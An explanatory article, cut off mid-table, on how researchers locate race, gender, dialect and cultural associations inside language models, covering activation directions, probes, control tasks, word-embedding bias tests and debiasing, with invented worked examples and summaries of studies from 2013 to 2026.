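# Finding demographic, dialectal and cultural associations inside language models

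## What researchers look for inside a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further so that their answers suit human preferences, a step that researchers call alignment. The collected writing describes people of many races, genders, regions and religions, and it repeats common stereotypes about them. Race, gender, dialect and culture are attributes, meaning properties of a person or a text. Researchers want to know whether a model represents these attributes, and the stereotypes that go with them, in places inside it that they can find and test.

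This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers need access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models rarely give to outsiders. Most of the evidence therefore comes from 2025 and 2026 studies of open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The models studied have between 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger or newer models.

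### The parts of a model

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. The list a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer adds its output to a running list at each token position, which is called the residual stream.

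Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions, leaving aside a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. An attention head moves information between word positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it, which add up to 1, and then adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the list into a much longer one, whose entries are called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into probabilities for the next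 token.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial list of numbers plus everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Researchers can therefore study what each component contributed. In "Jamal has applied for the post of", information about the name starts at "Jamal", but by the middle layers an attention head may have copied some of it to "post". So researchers who claim that a model holds information about race have to specify the layer and word position.

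### Recognition, association, use and misapplication

An employer might ask a model to screen two job applications that are identical except that one candidate is called Jamal and the other Greg. Both names appear in the title of a well-known field experiment on American hiring by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Four things can then happen inside the model and after it runs, and studies often fail to distinguish them.

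If a model reads two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, "Jamal" or "Greg", it recognises the attribute of race when the differences between its activations reveal the race each name suggests. Researchers can test for this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from activations. An association links the attribute to something else. For example, the model might give the word "secretary" a higher probability after "Jamal" than after "Greg". An association becomes a stereotype when the model applies it to individuals because of their group. The model uses the attribute if it affects the decision, so that changing only the name changes the answer to "Should we interview this candidate?"

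Misapplication is the wrong use of an association. In this case, the use is wrong because the qualifications are the same and race has no bearing on the job. Measuring the model cannot establish this by itself, because the standard for judging the use comes from outside the model. If a lawyer asks the same model whether an employer has discriminated between Jamal and Greg, the model has to recognise what the names signal about race and use that information to answer.

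A model can recognize a user's race without using it in every kind of advice. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models and also asked the models to guess the user's race. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 guessed correctly for 99.3% of the users whom the prompt explicitly described as Black. Whether it took a user to be Black or White made no measurable difference to its advice on seeing a doctor, but shifted the salary it suggested by about $1,240.

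OLMo-2, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern. It never guessed "Black" from requests in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. Yet its answers differed more between African American English and Standard American English than the other models' answers did. The ratios on the three tasks were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92, where 1 means no difference. The dialect seems to affect the model's answers without the model linking it to Black speakers, but the activations may hold information that the guesses do not express. Tonneau and colleagues also caution that such guesses are not direct evidence of what a model represents internally.

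### How an attribute enters a text

A cue is anything in a text that signals an attribute. The most direct cue is a label, such as a note in the prompt that the user is a Black man. A first name is less direct, and it also hints at age and social class. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) replaced the names on résumés with membership of a college alumni network. They compared Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, which have roughly similar standing and are in the same two cities. Models still treated the groups differently. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region.

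Dialect changes the wording of the request itself, as when Tonneau and colleagues changed "I have had" to "I done had" in medical prompts. The language of a prompt can also be a cue to culture, though apparently a weak one. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, in which a model's answers came closer to a population's views when it was told to take the country's perspective than when it was prompted in the population's language.

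Different cues for the same group can affect a model differently, yet many studies use a single cue as though they were interchangeable. Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved a model's answers away from its answers to the same prompts without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users were almost identical under the same type of cue (a correlation of about 0.98), but the shifts for the same group agreed much less across different types of cue (about 0.66). In 8 of 9 combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. Weeber and colleagues compared six cues in seven models and found stronger overall agreement between cues, but they also report that the choice of cue can change the conclusion about bias, and that highly explicit cues produce larger differences. Locating "race" inside a model with labels therefore doesn't show that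 names or dialect act through the same place.

### A concept as a direction

Researchers usually work on the assumption that a list of 4,096 numbers can hold a concept such as race or gender as a direction, a line in activation space along which the attribute varies. Karvonen and Marks describe the standard way to find such a direction. The researcher runs the model on texts from two groups, averages the activations within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

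Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers below are invented.

| Text | Activation | Position along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| First application, Jamal | (3, 7) | 7.4 |
| Second application, Jamal | (7, 3) | 6.6 |
| First application, Greg | (4, −1) | 1.6 |
| Second application, Greg | (0, 3) | 2.4 |

The average for Jamal is (5, 5) and the average for Greg is (2, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To place a text on the line, we multiply its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then add the results. This calculation is called a projection. The Jamal texts average 7 and the Greg texts average 2. A new text with activation (4, 3) would land at 4.8, slightly on the Jamal side of the midpoint at 4.5.

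Neither number separates the groups by itself. One Greg text has a higher first number than one Jamal text, and both groups include a text whose second number is 3. The direction separates the groups without overlap, which is one reason researchers often prefer directions to single neurons. An attribute with many values, such as culture, may need several directions, which together span a subspace.

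The method picks up every average difference between the two sets of texts, including unwanted ones. If the Jamal applications had also been longer, the direction would have mixed race with length. A concept also may not lie along a line. Barez and colleagues count the success of probes and of steering (adding to activations along a direction to shift the output) as support for the idea that concepts lie along lines. But they also list representations that straight lines describe badly, and they treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings. Even a direction that works may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

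### Why outputs are not enough

Researchers do this laborious work because asking a model does not reveal what it associates with a group. The best-known evidence is in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), by Bai, Wang and colleagues. They first gave GPT-4 three existing bias tests, and it did well on all of them. For example, when a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

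They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Reaction time isn't a useful measure for a model, so they instead asked the model to go through a list of words and write one of two group terms after each. The score is the share of words in one category that receive the stereotypical term, plus the corresponding share for the other category, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after 5 of 7 humanities subjects and "boy" after 5 of 7 sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

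Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight aligned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They report bias on 19 of them; Asian and Hispanic names were the exceptions. Larger models tended to show more bias. In a companion test of decisions, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each to one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one, and to assign Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, much of the effect disappeared. For example, GPT-4 answered yes to a female student studying science in 91% of cases.

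GPT-4's results on the two tests were related, with each additional point on its association score multiplying the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.68. Some caution is needed with that figure because the model completed both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed. The association test also has no neutral answer, so even a slight leaning can produce a lopsided list of pairings.

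The word "black" is harder to interpret because it names a colour as well as a race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. Alignment cut the model's agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6% to 8.13%, but raised the share of stereotypical pairings for "black" from 64.1% to 91.4%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned model's share fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. The model may have been pairing bad things with a dark colour without recognising race at all. The pairings alone could not settle this, so the researchers examined the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B using a form of patching, which replaces activations from one run of the model with those from another. Their results favoured the colour explanation.

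Models newer than those of 2024 still show a gap between direct and indirect tests, though its size varies by model. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports no bias when researchers ask directly, but mostly negative pairings for "transgender" when they use word lists. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models paired words from Straattaal, a multiethnic variety of Dutch, with names that suggest a migration background. Claude-4.5-sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B showed hardly any bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaces group labels with typical characteristics of the group. This change lowered Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.76 on questions that don't give enough information to answer, although closed models' answers leaned less towards stereotypes than those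 of open-weight models.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can lower its bias score. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. The drop in Claude's score could mean that reasoning weakens the association, or that the association is unchanged but the model stops acting on it.

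A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what influenced its decision. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points, the reverse of the racial pattern in GPT-4's job recommendations. Changing the demographic signal flipped the decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.

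### Bias, knowledge or artefact

Researchers who find an attribute in a model's activations may still disagree about what to call it, partly because they use the word "bias" differently. Bai and colleagues follow social psychology and count a stereotypical association as bias in itself. Tonneau and colleagues use the word only for differences between groups where demographics should not affect the outcome. An apparent encoding can be classed as bias, knowledge or an artefact. It is bias if the model uses it to treat people differently where their group should not matter. It is knowledge if it captures something true about the world or about language that some tasks properly require. It is an artefact if the model does not have the encoding and the method of measurement, or some accidental difference between the texts, only made it seem to.

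## Associations measured between word vectors

Researchers began measuring stereotypes inside language software before chat assistants existed. The software of the mid-2010s stored one fixed list of numbers for each word, called a word vector or word embedding. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found a gender direction among these vectors and tried to remove it. Researchers who study present-day models still use versions of these methods and run into some of the same problems.

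### Learning a vector for each word

A program learns word vectors from which words appear near each other in ordinary text. In the skip-gram method, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, extended and sped up, the program goes through a large collection of text word by word. It uses each word's vector to predict the words just before and after it, then adjusts the vector to improve the prediction. The predicted probability of a neighbour is

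p(neighbour | word) = exp(u · v) / Σ exp(u′ · v)

Here v is the word's vector, u is a second vector the program stores for the neighbour, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The dot stands for the multiply-and-add calculation of a projection. The sum is slow to compute with a vocabulary of 692,000 words, so Mikolov and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which the program only has to distinguish a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random.

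Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors are close even if the two words rarely appear next to each other. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. When Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and added the one for "France", the word whose vector was closest to the result was "Paris".

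### The gender direction and its removal

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) did similar arithmetic with word vectors of 300 numbers each, learned from Google News articles. It completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough gender direction, but a single pair is unreliable. "Man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb. The researchers therefore computed the differences within ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. They then found the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them. This direction accounted for most of the total variation.

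On the simpler she–he line, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", while "maestro" and "skipper" lay furthest towards "he". The positions of occupations correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypical each job was, and at 0.81 with positions in a second set of vectors, which came from different text and a different algorithm. These associations can differ from simple counts of word pairs. "Male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", probably because writers leave out what readers will assume, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to "female".

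To remove gender from a word that should be neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the part of its vector that lies along the gender direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here w is the word's vector, g is the gender direction with length 1, and w · g is the word's position along it. After the subtraction, that position is zero. The researchers then rescaled the vector to its original length of 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally far from both. They used dictionary definitions to help pick 218 words that should keep their gender, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective.

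After the removal, the share of the top 150 she–he analogies that most of the crowd workers rating them judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" went from "nurse" to "physician", and scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

Analogies turned out to be a poor way to measure bias. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that the way researchers implemented them exaggerated some biases and perhaps hid others. The usual search excludes the words in the question, so "man is to doctor as woman is to" cannot return "doctor" even if "doctor" is the nearest word. Nissim and colleagues still accept that word vectors contain human biases.

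### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017) offered a more systematic measure. It was modelled on the Implicit Association Test, as was Bai and colleagues' later measure for chat models. Instead of reaction times, it used the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

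The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names. It also needs two sets of comparison words, A and B, such as career and family words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with A) − (mean cosine of w with B)

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size puts the difference on a standard scale:

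effect size = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

The cosines in this small example are invented.

| Name | salary | office | home | wedding | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |

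The male names' scores sum to 0.30 and the female names' scores to −0.30, so the test statistic is 0.60. The mean scores are 0.15 and −0.15, a difference of 0.30, and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.158. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is therefore 0.30 / 0.158, or about 1.90.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a result. It divides the same names into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is at least as high. Four names allow only six divisions, so even the most extreme result has a one in six probability of arising by chance. Eight male and eight female names, the number Caliskan and colleagues used, allow 12,870 divisions.

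With those names and eight words each for career and family, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81. The effect size for people was 0.72, but they warn against comparing the two because the "subjects" of their test are words. They also found that European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and related this to Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment.

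Later work found flaws in the test. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that the test systematically overestimates bias, and that a researcher can make almost any word look gendered relative to another by choosing the right comparison words. Using a different measure, the paper finds that skip-gram vectors do not, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in the training text. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) adds that the test is sensitive to how often words occur in the training text, and that scores from such tests do not correlate with bias in applications built on the vectors.

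### Agreement with occupation statistics

Many of the associations match real statistics. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how much closer they were to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. For names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Taylor, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who are women was 0.84.

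Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison to a century of American text. They measured the average distance from occupation words to words for women, and subtracted it from the distance to words for men. In the Google News vectors, this difference accounted for about 50% of the variation in women's relative share of occupations. In separate vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990, the relationship was significant in every decade, though it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the weakest. As women entered more occupations after the 1950s, the occupation words moved closer to words for women.

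The match was weaker for ethnicity. Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent each group, and the word-vector associations accounted for 28% of the variation between occupations in the Hispanic share of workers and 6.5% in the Asian share. They could not include Black Americans, whose common surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

These results soon raised the question of whether such associations should be treated as bias or as knowledge. Caliskan and colleagues pointed out that a link between gender and jobs would be harmful in judging applicants but useful in analysing historical job advertisements, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to "err on the side of neutrality". The vectors also hold more than accurate statistics. Garg and colleagues found that in each decade's vectors, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words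 for men. Where an occupation word was more closely associated with women than the workforce would predict, crowd workers also tended to rate the job as more stereotypically female, with a correlation of 0.81. When the study's 2017 preprint included both measures in one regression, the crowd's stereotypes still predicted the associations, but women's actual share of the occupation was no longer a significant predictor.

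Word vectors remain useful for measuring stereotypes in a body of text. *Sexist textbooks*, for instance, applies them to 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries.

### What remained after the removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that projecting out the gender direction leaves much of the gender information in place. They examined Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and a second set, GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. They excluded words that have a gender by definition, such as "mother".

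In one test, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original gender direction. An algorithm given no gender labels then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters by similarity. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

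| Test | Google News vectors, before | after removal | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each vector has three numbers and the first is the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After removal |
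|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.8, 0.1) | (0, 0.8, 0.1) |
| receptionist | (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) | (0, 0.7, 0.2) |
| captain | (−0.5, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |
| boss | (−0.4, 0.1, 0.7) | (0, 0.1, 0.7) |

With the gender direction removed, none of the words leans towards "he" or "she", but "nurse" is still next to "receptionist" and far from "captain". A program that sorts résumés could learn to prefer one group of words to the other without using gender openly. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect links in their original vectors, where "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". They attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. Their measure counted only the similarity that disappeared with the gender direction, so it could not detect gender associations that remained elsewhere in the vectors.

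The theoretical result in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* fits this finding. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, projection has the same effect as training on text that is unbiased with respect to the words that define the direction. In such text, "he" and "she" could be used in the same way while nurses are still grouped with receptionists.

Gonen and Goldberg tested only the most strongly gendered words, so the classifier could be less accurate for a typical word. Its success also does not prove that an application would use the gender information. But the tests show that a direction can measure an attribute well even when the vectors also encode that attribute elsewhere. Methods for erasing attributes from present-day models face the same problem.

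### Vectors that depend on context

From 2018, models such as ELMo and BERT computed a new vector for a word each time it appeared, so "nurse" can have different vectors in "the nurse lost his keys" and "the nurse lost her keys". A researcher testing "nurse" first has to choose a sentence and a layer.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) collected the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 computed for the same word in different sentences. He then calculated how much of their variation a single fixed vector, like those in older models, could explain at best. After he corrected for the similarity that any words would have, the average was below 5% in every layer of all three models. Vectors for the same word also differed more in the upper layers.

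The correction was necessary because context-dependent vectors point in a narrow range of directions. Two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers and almost 1 in its last layer. A high cosine between "nurse" and "woman" is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model associates them. The association test subtracts one average cosine from another, which cancels any similarity that all words share. The remaining differences may be tiny, but dividing them by their standard deviation can still produce a large effect size.

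Researchers have tried several ways to measure associations in models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) places the association test's words in sentences such as "he likes math" and compares log probabilities instead of cosines, so it measures the model's output rather than its vectors. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) describes averaging a word's vectors over many sentences, which produces a single fixed vector but also averages out the influence of context.

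A fixed direction still works in a model's first layer, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that projecting out the he–she direction from this layer of ELMo made its later predictions more neutral. This projection cannot remove gender information that the model picks up afterwards from the rest of the sentence. Word vectors also cannot capture a cue that lies in a grammatical form, as in "I done had", rather than in any single word.

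In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that ELMo's vectors for occupation words carry gender information from both the surrounding sentence and the occupation itself. They took 400 sentences, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and compared the occupation words' vectors before and after. Two principal components stood out, whereas older word vectors had one. The first separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the second separated occupations such as "lawyer" and "developer" from others such as "cashier" and "nurse", regardless of the pronoun.

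Zhao and colleagues then trained a classifier, an early example of a probe, to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word alone. In "the engineer went back to her home", it had to predict from the vector for "engineer" that the engineer was a woman. It was right for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women, so the occupation word's vector contained information about the pronoun. The lower accuracy for women may come from ELMo's training text, which contained 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones.

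## Reading demographic attributes from activations with probes

The classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on ELMo's vectors was a probe. Researchers now use the same method on chat models, where they can read the activations at any layer and word position. Training changes only the probe, not the model.

### Training a probe

The researcher first collects texts with known labels, such as chats with men and chats with women, and runs the model on each of them. At one layer and one token position, often the last, the researcher saves the activation. Some of the texts form a training set and the rest serve for testing. On the training set, the researcher fits a logistic regression:

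p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty for large weights. For an attribute with several values, such as race, the researcher fits one set of weights per value.

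The weights define a direction in activation space, as a difference of means does. In the invented example of Jamal and Greg, suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the constant is −4.5. The first Jamal application is at 7.4 along this direction, so its probability of belonging with the Jamal texts is σ(7.4 − 4.5) = σ(2.9), or about 0.95. For the new text, at 4.8, the probability is σ(0.3), or about 0.57. On real data the two methods can give different directions, because logistic regression fits the weights that best separate the labels.

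Accuracy on the training texts means very little, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can usually fit any labelling of up to 4,097 texts, even a random one. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the held-out texts, and they repeat the procedure at every layer to see where the attribute becomes readable.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well on held-out texts even if the model hasn't grouped anything by race. Suppose every text contains one of fifty first names, and the same names appear in training and testing. If the activations only distinguish the names, the probe can still memorise which race each name suggests.

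Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this kind of memorisation. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's vector for the word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels follow no pattern, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

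selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer, which can also learn curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising, which is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

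Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify individual words there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the design of the control task. The paper points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. Barez and colleagues describe a more general version, in which the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs.

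A selective probe still shows only that information about the attribute is available. If a model has to begin a letter with "Dear Jamal", it must carry the name through its layers, and a probe could read race from those activations even if race had no effect on the hiring decision in the letter. Linear probes have the same limit because they are trained without using the model's output, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports a common belief that they reveal what the model uses, while more complex probes may pick up information that it does not use.

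### The age, gender and class of a chat user

The best-known use of probes on demographic attributes is a dashboard that showed people what a chatbot's activations indicated about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it for LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They had no real chats labelled with users' demographics, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained probes on the residual stream at the last token.

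On the held-out 20% of conversations, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. That inference is weak because, before the first layer, the word "is" is represented by the same list of numbers in every conversation, so accuracy at that position would rise even if attention heads merely copied words like "dress" to it.

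The probes were less accurate with real people. Nineteen volunteers asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan while the dashboard displayed the predictions. After six turns, the predictions for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Most volunteers were students or researchers, so these figures may not hold for other users. Some errors matched the chatbot's behaviour. For example, the dashboard labelled one man female while the chatbot recommended dresses.

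Chen and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations in layers 20 to 29, once for each of two contrasting groups, and asked GPT-4 to match the resulting answers to the groups. They compared the original probes with a second set, trained on the last token of the user's message instead of the added sentence.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
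|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Added sentence: successful steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| User's message: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| User's message: successful steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that read the attributes slightly less accurately were better at changing the answers, so accuracy is a poor guide to which direction most affects the output. In one troubling example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status.

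### Attributes inferred from stereotypes

A serious flaw in the invented conversations is that a probe trained on them might detect talk of cars or clothes instead of the user's gender. GPT-3.5 had instructions to make each conversation reflect that gender, and it often did so through stereotyped topics. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) raise this objection in *Reading Between the Prompts* and separate stated attributes from stereotyped topics, using 14,000 conversations built from templates. The user states an attribute at the start of some conversations, as in "Hello I am a 16-year-old", but not others. The user then makes six rounds of requests about neutral items, such as bread, or items that research links to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

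The researchers trained probes on the opening statements alone, with an extra class for "no information", in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers in all three models. This is unsurprising when the user has just named the group, but it meant the probes worked without any stereotyped items in their training data. They then applied the probes to the full conversations and averaged the results over the last five layers.

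When users stated no race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, up from 7.4% without the items. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly about the user's attributes, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned such items asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

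The probes may be less reliable on these conversations than on the short introductions they were trained on. Even in neutral conversations, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards predicting that the user was a child, and Gemma's predictions for other attributes became more random. A conversation about miso soup might also move the activations towards "Asian" even if the model hasn't inferred that the user is Asian. Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar shift in the probabilities the models gave to words completing "I think the race of this user is", so the shift is less likely to be an error peculiar to the probes. But the mention of food could raise the probability of "Asian" in this test too.

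The probes were more accurate when users stated their identity, but they still made errors. The probe on Llama predicted the wrong gender for up to 38.6% of users who had stated their gender and then mentioned items associated with another gender. On Gemma, the probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for some groups, including non-binary and White users.

Neplenbroek and colleagues reduced this effect by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. By the end of the conversation, the model then gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. With too much steering, the answer degenerated into the name of the group. Steering towards "no information" did not work for users who had stated no group, even though the probe could recognise an introduction without demographic information.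 The models' answers to indirect requests, such as the one for a story, then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### Political ideology in attention heads

Probes can also predict a position on a scale. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) compares activations with DW-NOMINATE scores, an independent measure from political science that places American lawmakers from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) according to their votes. The researchers asked three models with 7 billion parameters to write a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress, including the president. The prompt named the politician but not the party.

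They trained a separate probe on each attention head, 1,024 in all for Llama 2. The probe predicts a score y from the head's activation x with a weighted sum, θ · x, and training minimises

Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large weights, with λ set to 1. The probe was trained on half of the politicians and tested on the other half, then the halves were swapped. The table shows rank correlations between predicted and actual scores, where 1 means that both put the politicians in the same order.

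| Model | Best head | Its layer | Best non-linear probe | 32 best heads together | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
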